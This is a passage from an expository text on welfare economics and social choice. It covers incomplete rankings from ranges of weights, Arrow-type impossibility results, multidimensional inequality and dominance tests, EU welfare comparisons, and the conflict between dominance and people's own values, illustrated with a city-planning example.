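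We can adapt the overall measure to the city by replacing the sure sum with a uniform plan, one that has the same score on every dimension. With no limits on the weights, plan a is unranked against every uniform plan between 5 and 8, a width of 3 points. A minimum weight of 0.2 reduces the width to 1.2, and a minimum of 0.3 reduces it to 0.3. Plan b's scores are more uneven, so its widths are larger, at 5, 2 and 0.5. A plan that scored 5 on every dimension would have a width of zero, however little the city had agreed about weights.

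Karni and Vierø define one person's ranking as more incomplete than another's if she is undecided wherever the other person is. This relation is itself incomplete, since one person may have vaguer beliefs and the other a less settled attitude to risk. To compare such people, Karni and Vierø resort to the widths, and therefore to a single number. In their model of choice between two securities, an investor whose beliefs and attitudes are both more incomplete is harder to predict and slower to respond to price changes.

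### Does every evaluator get a veto?

Allowing another weighting can remove rankings but never add one. Suppose each member of a city committee may propose a weighting, and a transport enthusiast proposes (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). Under those weights f scores 8.3 and d scores 7.7, so d no longer ranks above f, whatever weightings the other members propose. Each member can veto any ranking except those that follow from dominance, such as a above c.

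A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits the search for a fairer procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the problem as how to derive a social ranking from individual ones. Arrow required the procedure to work for any set of individual rankings and to respect the Pareto principle. He also required *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If there are at least three options and the social ranking must be complete and transitive, the only procedure that meets these requirements is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

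Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, dropped completeness and kept Arrow's other conditions. These conditions imply an *oligarchy* instead of a dictator. Society ranks x above y if everyone in the oligarchy prefers x to y, and leaves the pair unranked if two members have opposite preferences.

The proof starts from *decisive* groups, whose unanimous preferences always prevail. The whole society is decisive by the Pareto principle, so there must be a smallest decisive group. Suppose it consists of Ann, who prefers x to y, and Bob, who prefers y to x. Society cannot side with Bob or call it a tie. To see why, take a third option, w, which Ann ranks between x and y, Bob ranks below both, and everyone else ranks above y. Ann and Bob both prefer x to w, so society does too. If society also ranked y at least as high as x, transitivity would put y above w. But only Bob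 prefers y to w. By a standard lemma, anyone who can prevail against everybody else on one pair can prevail on every pair, so Bob would be decisive alone, and the group of two would not be the smallest. By the same argument, society cannot side with Ann, and similar reasoning covers larger groups.

If the procedure must also treat everyone alike, the oligarchy is the whole society. With a slightly stronger Pareto principle, the only rule left ranks x at least as high as y when everybody does. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking many pairs. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows that Arrow's result extends to incomplete orders under certain conditions, so letting individuals leave pairs unranked does not always avoid it.

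This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the intersection approach as a kind of vote, but Weymark's theorem covers only procedures that use only people's rankings. Under such a procedure Nero can veto the judgement that the fire made Rome worse off, but he loses that veto once we limit how much more his units can count than other people's. In his Nobel lecture, Sen makes the general point that even fairly weak comparisons between people are enough to escape Arrow's result. The city can do something similar by requiring reasons for any proposed weighting. The transport enthusiast would then have to explain why mobility should count 18 times as much as health.

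Gotoh weakens the veto in another way. Her rule ranks x above y if at least one evaluation does so and none ranks y above x, so an evaluation that does not rank the pair cannot block a ranking. She applies the rule to three groups: people harmed by historical injustice or disaster, people with extra needs such as a disability, and people in hardship with no identified cause. Each group's evaluation may rank policies only when they affect whether the group's worst-off members reach a basic level of capability.

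Without the restriction, the rule can produce a cyclic ranking, as when one evaluation ranks only x above y, another only y above z, and a third only z above x. Gotoh's evaluations avoid this by sorting policies into just three grades: those that secure the basic level for the group, those that fall short, and those where the comparison is unclear.

### When the people themselves are undecided

So far, each person has known what they prefer. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, asks what happens to utilitarianism when they do not. The paper starts from a theorem by John Harsanyi. If individuals and society all rank risky options by expected utility, and society respects the Pareto principle, then society must rank those options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Danan lets people leave pairs of options unranked, so each person has a set of possible utility functions instead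 of one. Keeping all the usual conditions, including completeness, is then impossible unless society is indifferent between all options.

The argument shows the danger of treating an unranked pair as a tie. Suppose everyone is so undecided that the case for x over y exactly mirrors the case for y over x. A complete ranking must then make them a tie. Now suppose people narrow the possibilities they are considering and all come to prefer x. Danan's other conditions imply that any social judgement that held for the wider set of possibilities must also hold for the narrower one. Society had judged x at least as good as y and y at least as good as x, so the tie remains even though everyone now prefers x. The same reasoning applies to any pair.

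In Danan's first solution, society gives up completeness and ranks x above y when every weighted sum in some set is higher for x. This is the intersection approach with weights on people and a range of possible utilities for each of them. A larger set ranks fewer pairs, and if it includes every possible weighting, only Pareto dominance is left. In the second solution, society keeps completeness and judges each option by its lowest weighted sum, but then its ranking of two risky options may change when both are mixed with the same third option. Danan also combines the two, using the unanimous ranking where it gives an answer and the lowest sum elsewhere. For the six plans with a minimum weight of 0.2, this combined rule would still leave a and d tied at 5.6.

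### Who sets the range?

This approach assumes that somebody has settled which weights are admissible. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, assume a consensus on the minimum and maximum weight for each dimension. People who cannot agree on a weight may well agree on a range, but they may not, and whoever sets the range has real power. With a minimum weight of 0.27, plan b survives because it beats a and d by 0.03 points at one corner, but raising the minimum to 0.28 eliminates it. An official who wanted to get rid of b could therefore do so by raising the minimum by 0.01, which would look like rounding.

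That example also suggests a deeper objection, that if nobody can justify a weight of exactly 0.5, nobody can justify a limit of exactly 0.27 either. Sen presents it as a strength that the mathematics allows for "precisely articulating the exact extent of inexactness", but on this objection nobody knows the exact extent. Piggins and Duddy, in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, let a social preference hold to a degree between 0 and 1, instead of either holding or not. That could remove the sudden jump at the boundary, but somebody would then have to justify the degrees.

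A better reply is to start with the plans and work back to the weights. Plan b can come first only if education has at least 5/11 of the total weight, or about 45%. The committee can ask whether education could reasonably deserve that much without knowing exactly where the range of admissible weights ends. If it clearly could not, no admissible weighting makes b the best plan, although b may still be unranked against a and d when compared with each separately. If the committee finds the question hard, it should keep b. The exact limits of the range matter only for plans that would be kept or dropped depending on weights near those limits, and the committee can identify these plans before it debates numbers.

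Sen's answer, as with the choice of capabilities, is public reasoning, which Gotoh describes "not as a ballot but as a process of public discussion". In a discussion, people have to defend their weights to those who would live with the results. It would be hard to tell the stallholder, whose hill town has no bus, that mobility should count for nothing. Sen points out that voting neglects the interests of people who do not vote, but a public meeting can just as easily neglect those who do not attend. The range of weights may then be too narrow because nobody at the meeting spoke for a weighting that many absent people hold.

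Setting the range too narrow is worse than setting it too wide, because a narrow range rules out plans that some residents had good reason to prefer, while a wide one only leaves the city with more plans to choose from. It therefore makes sense to start with a wide range and narrow it only when there is an argument for doing so. A minimum weight of only 0.125 eliminates f, so the committee could spend most of its time on whether education matters enough to keep b.

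## Comparing distributions: inequality in several dimensions

The six-plan table gives each plan one health score for the whole city. Plan a's score of 8 could mean that everyone's health is 8, or that half the residents are at 10 and the other half at 6. People who care about inequality would prefer the first outcome, but both appear in the table as 8. To tell them apart, the city needs a table for each plan with a row for every resident and a column for every dimension.

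Ranking such tables also raises the question of how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone who has little. Economists usually approach this by imagining *evaluators*, each of whom gives every life a value u and ranks distributions by the total. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, point out that u can either measure people's satisfaction or express a planner's view of how good a life is. Each evaluator applies the same u to everybody, which can clash with the Pareto principle when people value the dimensions differently. As with admissible weights, one distribution ranks above another only if all the evaluators agree.

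### Inequality in one dimension

With a single dimension such as income, the standard test counts one distribution as more equal than another if a series of *Pigou-Dalton transfers* can turn the second into the first. Such a transfer, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moves income from a richer person to a poorer one without widening the gap between them. In the earlier example, three people divided 12 units of income as P (2, 5, 5), Q (3, 3, 6) or R (1, 4, 7). R becomes P if the richest person gives one unit to each of the others, and Q if the middle and richest people each give one unit to the poorest. But no series of these transfers turns P into Q or Q into P.

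A *Lorenz curve*, named after the American economist Max Lorenz, shows the cumulative share of total income, counting from the poorest person upwards. The table gives the running totals.

| Division | Poorest person | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (2, 5, 5) | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Q (3, 3, 6) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| R (1, 4, 7) | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The curve plots these totals as shares, after dividing them by 12. One distribution *Lorenz-dominates* another if its curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. P and Q both dominate R, but their curves cross, so neither dominates the other.

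The mathematicians G. H. Hardy, John Littlewood and George Pólya proved that these two ways of comparing distributions always agree with each other and with a third. Gravel and Moyes (2008), in *Bidimensional Inequalities with an Ordinal Variable*, describe the result as the foundation of inequality measurement. For two distributions x and y of the same total among the same number of people, the following statements are equivalent, provided that x is not just y with the people reordered:

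1. A series of Pigou-Dalton transfers leads from y to x.
2. x Lorenz-dominates y.
3. Every inequality-averse evaluator ranks x at least as high as y.

An evaluator is *inequality-averse* if u is increasing and concave, meaning each extra unit of income adds value, but no more than the unit before it. A transfer then cannot lower the total, because the recipient gains at least as much as the donor loses.

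An evaluator who counts each person's income only up to a poverty line prefers the distribution with the smaller *poverty gap*, the amount it would take to bring everyone up to the line. With a line of 3, the gap is 1 in P and 0 in Q, so Q is better. With a line of 5, it is 3 in P and 4 in Q, so P is better. Over a finite set of incomes, any increasing concave u is equivalent to a weighted combination of such evaluators with different lines. So if a distribution has the smaller gap at every line, all inequality-averse evaluators prefer it or are indifferent. Comparing the gaps at every line is equivalent to comparing the Lorenz curves, which is why the evaluators need only those curves.

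In practice, Lorenz dominance can rank one distribution above another quite often. Gravel and Moyes cite a comparison of ten countries' income distributions that ranked 34 of the 45 pairs, even after allowing for sampling error. When the totals differ, economists use the *generalized Lorenz* test, which compares running totals rather than shares. The equivalence still holds if the series of transfers may also include outright gains.

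### Dimension by dimension or life by life

With several dimensions, these methods no longer agree, and problems arise even before we consider inequality. Fleurbaey and Trannoy give an example with two people and two goods, such as health and education.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution A | (2, 1.1) | (1.1, 2) |
| Distribution B | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

Taken one dimension at a time, A looks better. The health levels are 1.1 and 2 in A against 1 and 2 in B, and the education levels are the same. In general, A dominates B *dimension by dimension* if, on every dimension, the lowest level in A is at least the lowest in B, the second lowest in A is at least the second lowest in B, and so on.

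But A does not dominate B *life by life*. That would require pairing the people in A with those in B so that each person in A has at least as much of everything as their partner. This is impossible because B contains a life at (2, 2), and nobody in A has as much of both.

Each test corresponds to a different group of evaluators. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that A dominates B life by life exactly when every evaluator with an increasing u ranks A at least as high as B. Dominance dimension by dimension requires agreement only among evaluators who value each dimension separately and add up the results. An evaluator who adds the raw scores gets 6.2 for A and 6 for B, and so ranks A higher. One who multiplies health by education in each life gets 4.4 for A and 5 for B, and so ranks B higher. Multiplying is reasonable if schooling does little for people too ill to use it.

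This limits what the city can learn from a dashboard, however detailed. Even complete but separate statistics on health and education would not show whether the same people lack both. To find out, the city would need to survey the same residents on every dimension.

### Four ways to reduce inequality

Economists have proposed several ways to extend the Pigou-Dalton transfer to whole lives. We can illustrate them with the stallholder, whose life is (7, 3) in health and education if we leave out her mobility. A teacher's life is (3, 7) and a doctor's is (9, 7). In the conditions below, x and y are two people's lives before the change, x′ and y′ are their lives after it, and everyone else's life stays the same.

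| Rule | Condition | Example before | Example after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer in one dimension | On one dimension, the total is unchanged and both new levels lie between the old ones | (7, 3), (3, 7) | (6, 3), (4, 7) | Better |
| Bundle transfer | x′ + y′ = x + y, and x ≥ x′ ≥ y′ ≥ y on every dimension | (9, 7), (7, 3) | (8, 6), (8, 4) | Better |
| Uniform majorization | x′ = λx + (1 − λ)y and y′ = (1 − λ)x + λy, with 0 < λ < 1 | (7, 3), (3, 7) | (6, 4), (4, 6) | Better |
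| Correlation-increasing majorization | x′ takes the higher level on each dimension and y′ the lower | (7, 3), (3, 7) | (7, 7), (3, 3) | Worse |

A *transfer in one dimension* makes two people more equal in that dimension, regardless of how they fare in the others. In the example, the city moves some clinic hours from the stallholder's district to the teacher's, which lowers her health by one point and raises his by one. Their health is now more equal, but if we judge a life by its total score, they were equally well off at 10 each and now have 9 and 11. Fleurbaey and Trannoy connect the rule favoring such transfers to *specific egalitarianism*, the view that people's access to certain goods, such as health care, should not depend on their income. The rule makes sense for someone who holds that view about every dimension, but it is hard to defend as a general account of inequality between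 lives.

A *bundle transfer* avoids this problem because the donor must start with at least as much of everything as the recipient, and must still have at least as much afterwards. The doctor can therefore give to the stallholder, but the rule does not apply to the stallholder and the teacher, since each is ahead on one dimension. When each person has the same rank on every dimension in both distributions, using bundle transfers leads to the same results as applying the generalized Lorenz test to each dimension separately. Fleurbaey and Trannoy take part of this result from work by Michel Le Breton.

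Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed *uniform majorization* in 1977. It replaces people's lives with weighted averages of them, using the same weights on every dimension. In the example λ is 0.75, so the stallholder's new life is three quarters her old one and one quarter the teacher's. She loses a point of health and gains a point of education. With n people, the general form is X′ = BX, where X is the table of lives and B is a *bistochastic* matrix, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1. A matrix that only reorders the people does not count. Tsui (1999), in *Multidimensional inequality and multidimensional generalized entropy measures*, explains that for two people this is the same as a pairwise transfer of an equal fraction of every dimension. With more people, some averages cannot be produced by any series of pairwise transfers.

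Kolm proved that one distribution is such an average of another exactly when all evaluators with a concave u rank the first at least as high as the second. This restores two of the three parts of the one-dimensional result, but Gravel and Moyes object that the transfers are too special. They must move the same fraction of every dimension, and they may take place between people like the stallholder and the teacher, neither of whom is clearly better off.

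None of these rules covers the last example in the table. If the stallholder had the higher level on both dimensions and the teacher the lower, health would still be 7 and 3, and so would education. Each dimension's Lorenz curve would be the same, but the stallholder would be better off on both. Tsui proves that uniform majorization can never rank such a change, because averaging people's levels without changing the set of levels on each dimension can only reorder the people. He therefore adds a separate rule, *correlation-increasing majorization*, under which concentrating advantages in this way makes a distribution more unequal. Foster and Lokshin, in *Multidimensional Inequality*, call such a change an "unfair rearrangement" and include an axiom about it among their core requirements for a measure.

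### Substitutes and complements

Tsui finds it compelling that inequality is worse when the same people have the advantage in every dimension, but some inequality-averse evaluators reject this judgement. Suppose one evaluator values a life by the square root of the sum of health and education, and another by the square root of their product. Both functions are concave, so both evaluators are averse to inequality. Compare two distributions of (health, education) between two people. In the first, the advantages are separate, (7, 3) and (3, 7), and in the second they are concentrated, (7, 7) and (3, 3). The first evaluator gives the separate advantages a total of 6.32 and the concentrated ones 6.19. The second evaluator gives them 9.17 and 10, and so prefers concentration.

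They disagree about how the dimensions interact. Let u₁₂ be the rate at which an extra unit of health gains value as education rises. If u₁₂ is negative, the dimensions are *substitutes*, because more of one makes extra units of the other less valuable. If it is positive, they are *complements*. The effect of concentrating the advantages is

u(7, 7) + u(3, 3) − u(7, 3) − u(3, 7),

which equals the total of u₁₂ over the square where both scores run from 3 to 7. Concentration is therefore worse if the dimensions are substitutes throughout that square and better if they are complements. If u₁₂ is zero, as when an evaluator adds up separate values for health and education, it makes no difference.

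In 1982 Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon used such signs to build tests for comparing whole populations. The tests assume that evaluators want more of both health and education, and they use a threshold for each. If evaluators regard the two as substitutes, one distribution passes the test against another when its share of people below both thresholds is no higher at any pair of thresholds. If they regard them as complements, its share of people above both must be no lower at any pair. With both thresholds at 1.5, distribution B has one person below both and distribution A has none. A's share is also no higher than B's at any other pair, so A is better if health and education are substitutes. If they are complements, the test does not rank A and B, because B has more people above both thresholds at 1.5 but A has more at 1.05.

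These tests do not include a dislike of inequality within each dimension. Atkinson and Bourguignon added one by also restricting the third and fourth derivatives of u, but few people have any view about which sign a fourth derivative should have. Muller and Trannoy (2012), in *Multidimensional inequality comparisons*, say that no simple criterion has won general support, partly because the conditions on u have limited appeal.

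Muller and Trannoy justify the assumption of substitutes by appealing to compensation. If society can use income to compensate people for bad health, an extra unit of income should count for more when it goes to someone who is ill. They also assume that this difference is at least as large among the poor as among the rich, since a rich person who is ill has a weaker claim to help. Under these assumptions, one distribution is better than another if it passes two tests. The first requires the total income poverty gap among people below a health threshold to be no higher than in the other distribution, for every poverty line and every health threshold. The second is the generalized Lorenz test on health.

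The interaction between health and education is less obvious. Muller and Trannoy (2003), in *A Dominance Approach to Well-being Inequality across Countries*, consider treating them as complements, since educated people may be better able to appreciate a long life. They reject this because international health aid would then have to favour the countries with the best education. They set the interaction to zero instead, but this is also awkward because it then makes no difference whether the same countries lack both health and education.

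I think the difficulty comes from asking u to do two jobs.

 

A welfare function can describe how much good an extra unit of health or schooling does someone, or express how strong a claim that person has to it. A child who is often ill may well get less out of a year of school, which makes health and schooling complements in the first sense. That is hardly a reason to prefer a city where the same children lack both to one where some children lack health and others lack schooling.

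### Transfers guided by overall well-being

The transfer rules discussed so far either leave out how well off people are overall or apply only when one person is ahead on everything. Bosmans, Lauwers and Ooghe (2006), in *A consistent multidimensional Pigou-Dalton transfer principle*, seek a rule without either limitation. In their example, one person has (70, 50) and another has (120, 30), and only the first dimension is transferable. We can think of the dimensions as income and health. If the healthier person gives some income to the richer one, whether inequality rises or falls depends on which of them was better off overall before the transfer.

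They use the social ranking itself to judge which life is better. If society would rather have everyone at (120, 30) than everyone at (70, 50), then (120, 30) is the better life. By this standard, the *consistent Pigou-Dalton principle* says that a transfer makes the distribution worse whenever the recipient is already at least as well off as the giver.

This sounds modest, but it almost dictates how to value a life. Suppose the social ranking is complete, treats everyone alike, favours more of every dimension, and adds up smooth individual values. Bosmans and colleagues prove that if every dimension is transferable, the total must take the form

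φ(p · x₁) + φ(p · x₂) + … + φ(p · xₙ),

where xᵢ is the life of person i, p is a list of positive weights, and p · xᵢ is the weighted sum of that person's levels. The function φ is increasing and strictly concave, so it gives priority to people whose weighted sum is low. The ranking may be as averse to inequality as we like, but it has to value each life with a single weighted score.

The proof starts with two people who are equally well off. Each is at least as well off as the other, so a small transfer of health in either direction must make things worse. That is possible only if an extra bit of health is worth the same to both. Suppose instead that the value of a life is the square root of health times education. The lives (9, 4) and (4, 9) are then equally good, at 6 each. Moving one point of health from the first to the second creates inequality, yet it raises the total from 12 to 12.37.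 A more concave φ does not solve the problem, because a small enough transfer would still raise the total.

The same reasoning applies to education, so the exchange rate between health and education must be the same in all equally good lives. The lines that connect equally good lives are therefore straight. A further step shows that the exchange rate is also the same at every level of well-being, so only weighted sums of health and education remain possible.

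If some dimensions are not transferable, the weighted sum covers only those that are, and the rest enter through a separate term. With income and health, the value of a life becomes φ(income + ψ(health)), where ψ can be any smooth increasing function. Treating health as non-transferable therefore allows a point of health to matter more when someone is ill. But the adjustment for health must be a fixed amount of money rather than a percentage of income, so a disability equivalent to losing €5,000 a year for a poor person must be equivalent to the same loss for a rich one.

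This formula also satisfies a condition that Sen proposed in *On Economic Inequality*. If one person would be worse off than another at every level of income, that person should receive more when society divides a fixed sum. Maximizing total utility can violate this condition, because someone with a severe disability may benefit less from each extra euro and so receive less money.

The theorem assumes a complete ranking, so it does not force the city to choose one set of weights. If the city has not settled on p or φ, it can extend the intersection approach from single options to whole populations. When any positive weights are allowed, this is Kolm's *budget dominance*. For every such set of weights, the city computes each person's weighted sum and applies the generalized Lorenz test to the results.

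Budget dominance ranks the separate advantages, (7, 3) and (3, 7), above the concentrated ones. If health has a share w of the weight, the weighted sums are 3 + 4w and 7 − 4w when the advantages are separate, and 7 and 3 when they are concentrated. Both pairs add up to 10, but the lower sum in the first pair is always above 3. The transfer of clinic hours, which left the stallholder at (6, 3) and the teacher at (4, 7), reduces inequality only if health has more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%. Below that, the stallholder ends up further behind than either of them was before. The city can therefore settle whether the transfer reduces inequality by agreeing on whether health's share of the weight is above or below 4/7.

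### A full equivalence for income and health

None of these approaches recovers everything that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya proved for one dimension. Faure and Gravel (2021) do so for a more limited problem, in which people differ in income and in one other characteristic, such as health, that can be ranked but not transferred. They prove that four statements about two income distributions are equivalent:

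1. A series of income transfers leads from one to the other, each from a richer person with a higher rank to a poorer person with a lower rank. (The ranks may also be equal.)
2. Every evaluator agrees that the change is an improvement, provided that extra income counts for less as either income or rank rises.
3. The poverty gap does not rise for any set of poverty lines, as long as a higher rank never has a higher line.
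4. The change passes a new test, similar to Lorenz dominance, based on the total income of the poorest people.

Suppose an ill person has an income of 10 and a healthy person has 20. If the healthy person gives 4 to the ill person, the incomes become 14 and 16. With a poverty line of 18 for both, their combined poverty gap falls from 8 to 6. The restriction on the lines rules out a line of 20 for the healthy person and 10 for the ill person, which would make the same transfer raise the gap from 0 to 4. It reflects the idea that a given income goes less far for someone who is ill.

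The hard part was proving that passing the poverty test guarantees that a series of transfers exists. *Equality among Unequals* (Faure and Gravel, 2017) explains that Gravel and Moyes came close in 2012, but only by adding imaginary people to both distributions and allowing transfers between them and the real people. Faure and Gravel give an algorithm that constructs the transfers among the real people alone.

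The result only compares ways of dividing a fixed total income among people whose health stays the same, so it could help the city design a disability benefit but not choose between building clinics and schools. It also leaves some transfers undecided. If the ill person is the richer of the two, the first statement does not cover a transfer in either direction, for the same reason that bundle transfers do not apply to the stallholder and the teacher.

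### How many European countries can be ranked

Applying these tests to real populations gives a sense of how much they leave undecided. In *Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons of EU Member States*, Hussain, Siersbæk and Østerdal (2018) compared 24 EU countries in 2005, 2009 and 2013, using surveys that asked each person about income, health and education. They sorted income into four levels, self-reported health into five and education into three, which gives 60 possible combinations.

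Their test extends dominance between individual lives to whole populations. One country dominates another if we could turn the first distribution into the second by moving people only to worse lives. Equivalently, every evaluator who wants more of each dimension must rank the first country at least as high. The test requires no weights, no assumption about whether the dimensions are substitutes and no aversion to inequality. For three dimensions with these levels, each comparison requires checking 116,424 inequalities.

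The 24 countries form 276 pairs. The test ranked 45 of them in 2005, 40 in 2009 and 43 in 2013, leaving about 84% unranked. Each dimension taken alone ranked far more pairs. In 2005, income ranked 241, health 179 and education 151. Sweden was ahead of Spain on all three that year but did not dominate it jointly, just as distribution A is ahead of B on each dimension but not life by life.

The rankings that did emerge mostly put northern and western countries above southern and eastern ones. In 2005 Germany dominated seven countries, and 14 countries dominated Portugal. These results depend on how people rate their own health. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Danes and Swedes tend to overrate their health, while Germans and Spaniards tend to underrate theirs.

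They also compared each country with itself over time. Latvia and Poland were better off in both 2009 and 2013 than in 2005, the Czech Republic was better off in 2009 than in 2005, and no country had become worse off. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the financial crisis did not lower welfare in this broad sense, but that goes too far, because an unranked pair is not evidence that nothing got worse. Between 2009 and 2013, the income distribution deteriorated in 15 countries, but education improved in 23 of the 24. A gain in education prevents the earlier year from dominating the later one, so the test could not have detected a decline in those 23 countries, however far incomes had fallen.

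Adding assumptions makes it possible to rank more pairs. In *Value-driven Multidimensional Welfare Analysis*, Argyris, Østerdal and Hussain (2023) compared 31 European countries on the same three dimensions. Requiring u to be concave markedly increased the number of ranked pairs, and adding a few explicit value judgements increased it dramatically. One judgement was that an improvement in health, up to the second-highest level, matters more than any one-step rise in income.

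Argyris and colleagues also object to assuming that two dimensions are substitutes, or complements, at every level. Their method lets people limit such a judgement to the levels where they are willing to make it. In the European comparison, they assumed that better health adds more to a life when income is lower, but only up to the middle income level. A city could do the same by asking residents to compare a few specific lives and checking which pairs of plans their answers rank.

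## When people value the dimensions differently

If the city asks its residents to compare lives, their answers will differ. Suppose the stallholder thinks a point of health is worth four points of education, while the teacher thinks a point of education is worth four points of health. If we leave out mobility again, the stallholder prefers her present life of (7, 3) to the evening-school life of (6, 6). The teacher would rather have (6, 6), and neither of them is obviously mistaken.

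Under dominance, a person who has more health and more education than another is better off, however much each dimension counts. This claim seems modest, as does the claim that a person's own values settle which of two lives would be better for that person, but the two contradict each other when we compare the lives of different people. They don't conflict when we compare two lives open to the same person, since anyone who wants more of everything prefers the life that dominates.

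### Rawls's indexing problem

The difficulty first arose for the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the worst-off group. He measured how well off people are by their *primary goods*, such as income, wealth and positions of authority, which are useful whatever someone wants from life. To identify the worst-off group, a society has to weight these goods and combine them into an index.

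Rawls thought weighting the different goods was easier than it looked. He argued that weights matter only within the worst-off group, as long as we are sure that everyone else is better off. He thought we usually can be, because other people "frequently have more of each primary good". For the worst-off group itself, he suggested asking which combination of goods a representative member would rationally prefer. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, traces the later debate. Arrow replied that weighing several goods against one another is in principle as hard as comparing people's utilities. The philosopher Richard Arneson posed a dilemma. Using the same weights for everyone means judging people with unusual values by someone else's idea of a good life. But if the weights follow each person's preferences, Rawls seems to be back to measuring satisfaction, which he had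 set out to avoid.

Sen's answer was the intersection approach, which relies on the rankings people share. People with different aims may still rank many bundles of goods the same way, and they will at least all prefer a larger bundle to a smaller one. Sen thought such shared judgements "can indeed take us quite a distance". Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, proved that these judgements cannot solve Rawls's problem, because using the intersection approach to compare people is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences.

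### A proof in four comparisons

The shortest version of the argument comes from Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*. Let (x, i) stand for person i with bundle x, where a bundle can contain goods, opportunities or functionings. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. Two people rank some pair of bundles oppositely. Person i is better off with x than with y, and person j is better off with y than with x.
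2. Equal bundles count equally. Person i with x is exactly as well off as person j with x, and the same holds for y.
3. The ranking is consistent. If each case in a chain is at least as well off as the next, and somewhere strictly better off, the chain cannot return to where it started.

Write > for "better off than" and ~ for "exactly as well off as". The first two assumptions give

(x, i) > (y, i) ~ (y, j) > (x, j) ~ (x, i),

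so person i with x is better off than person i with x. This breaks the third assumption. In our example, the stallholder at (7, 3) would have to be better off than herself.

The second assumption is part of the usual form of dominance, in which a person who has at least as much of everything as another person is at least as well off. Two people with the same bundle each have at least as much of everything as the other, so they must be equally well off.

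An incomplete ordering can't avoid the problem by leaving more pairs unranked, because the proof doesn't require every pair to have a ranking or satisfaction to be measurable. It uses only four comparisons, and anyone who accepts both dominance and people's own values must accept all four. The two people need to disagree about only one pair of bundles.

### Dropping the claim about equal bundles

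The conflict remains even if we drop the second assumption and allow that the stallholder and the teacher may not be equally well off at (7, 3). Pattanaik and Xu (2007) showed this in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*. Their version of dominance ranks one person as better off only when that person has more on some dimension and no less on any other, so it does not cover equal bundles.

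Tungodden and Vallentyne weaken the principle again. They apply it only when one person has more on every dimension, and conclude only that this person is at least as well off. The proof now also needs *continuity*: a preference for one bundle over another must still hold when the first gets worse and the second gets better by small enough amounts. For instance, the teacher prefers (6, 6) to (7, 3), and he still prefers (5.9, 5.9) to (7.1, 3.1), which is enough to complete the cycle.

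| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| The stallholder at (7, 3) is better off than at (6, 6) | Her own values |
| The stallholder at (6, 6) is at least as well off as the teacher at (5.9, 5.9) | Dominance |
| The teacher at (5.9, 5.9) is better off than at (7.1, 3.1) | His own values |
| The teacher at (7.1, 3.1) is at least as well off as the stallholder at (7, 3) | Dominance |

Continuity fails when one dimension has absolute priority, for example if the smallest gain in health outweighs any loss of education and mobility. Few people have such values, and the failure would help only if everyone gave priority to the same dimension. If the stallholder put health first and the teacher put education first, all four rows of the table would still hold.

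### Why more of everything may not be enough

Tungodden and Vallentyne also give an example that makes the result less surprising. One person has 100 oranges and 1 apple, and cares almost only about apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost only about oranges. Dominance ranks the first person above the second because she has more of both fruits, even though she has very little of her favourite and he has plenty of his.

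As Fleurbaey explains the intuition, the apple lover is so far from her ideal mix that we could easily make her better off with a bundle that the orange lover would not accept in exchange for his own, such as ten apples and no oranges.

This example is persuasive partly because the tastes are so extreme. Hardly anybody is indifferent to being well nourished, so someone might accept the example for fruit but reject it for functionings. That objection seems right about how serious the conflict is in practice, since when people's values are similar, dominance will overrule them only in fairly close comparisons. But the proof applies to any disagreement, however small, so the two principles are still inconsistent.

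*On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) describes the same conflict outside comparisons between people. In one case, from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a buyer judges cars on comfort and style, giving more weight to comfort if both cars are Mercedes and more to style if both are Bentleys. He prefers a Mercedes at (7, 3) to one at (6, 6), and a Bentley at (6, 6) to one at (7, 3). If he also applies dominance across the two makes, his preferences form a cycle just like the one in the table. In both cases, the weights depend on something that dominance ignores, either the make of the car or whose life we are judging.

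The conflict also remains when we compare capabilities instead of functionings. Fleurbaey extends the proof to sets of possible lives, which he compares by matching lives across them, as in Sen's rule. He grants that dominance is more attractive here, since a person with a badly composed set can at least choose within it. But giving people sets that suit their values would be better still, so he sees no reason to ignore those values when comparing sets.

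### Transfers that everyone would rather undo

Disagreement also undermines the rules for reducing inequality. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that even the bundle transfer rule conflicts with the Pareto principle as soon as two people have different preferences. This rule seemed the safest because the donor is never behind the recipient on any dimension. Four ways of dividing health and education between the stallholder and the teacher illustrate this conflict.

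| Division | Stallholder | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| K | (5, 3) | (5, 5) |
| L | (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| M | (5, 5) | (3, 5) |
| N | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |

K becomes L if the teacher gives the stallholder a point of education, so L is at least as good as K. M becomes N if the teacher gives the stallholder a point of health, so N is at least as good as M. But both people prefer K to N. Compared with N, K gives the teacher more health and the same education. It gives the stallholder one more point of health and two fewer points of education, which the stallholder thinks is well worth it. Both also prefer M to L, for the mirror-image reasons. By the Pareto principle, K is therefore better than N, and M is better than L. Together, the four judgements imply that L is at least as good as K, which is better than N, which is at least as good as M, which is better than L.

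The cycle remains even if one principle takes priority and the other applies only where the first gives no ranking. If the Pareto principle comes first, it cannot rank K against L or M against N, because in each pair one person gains and the other loses, so the transfer rule ranks those two pairs. Putting the transfer rule first gives the same result, because it does not rank the other two pairs.

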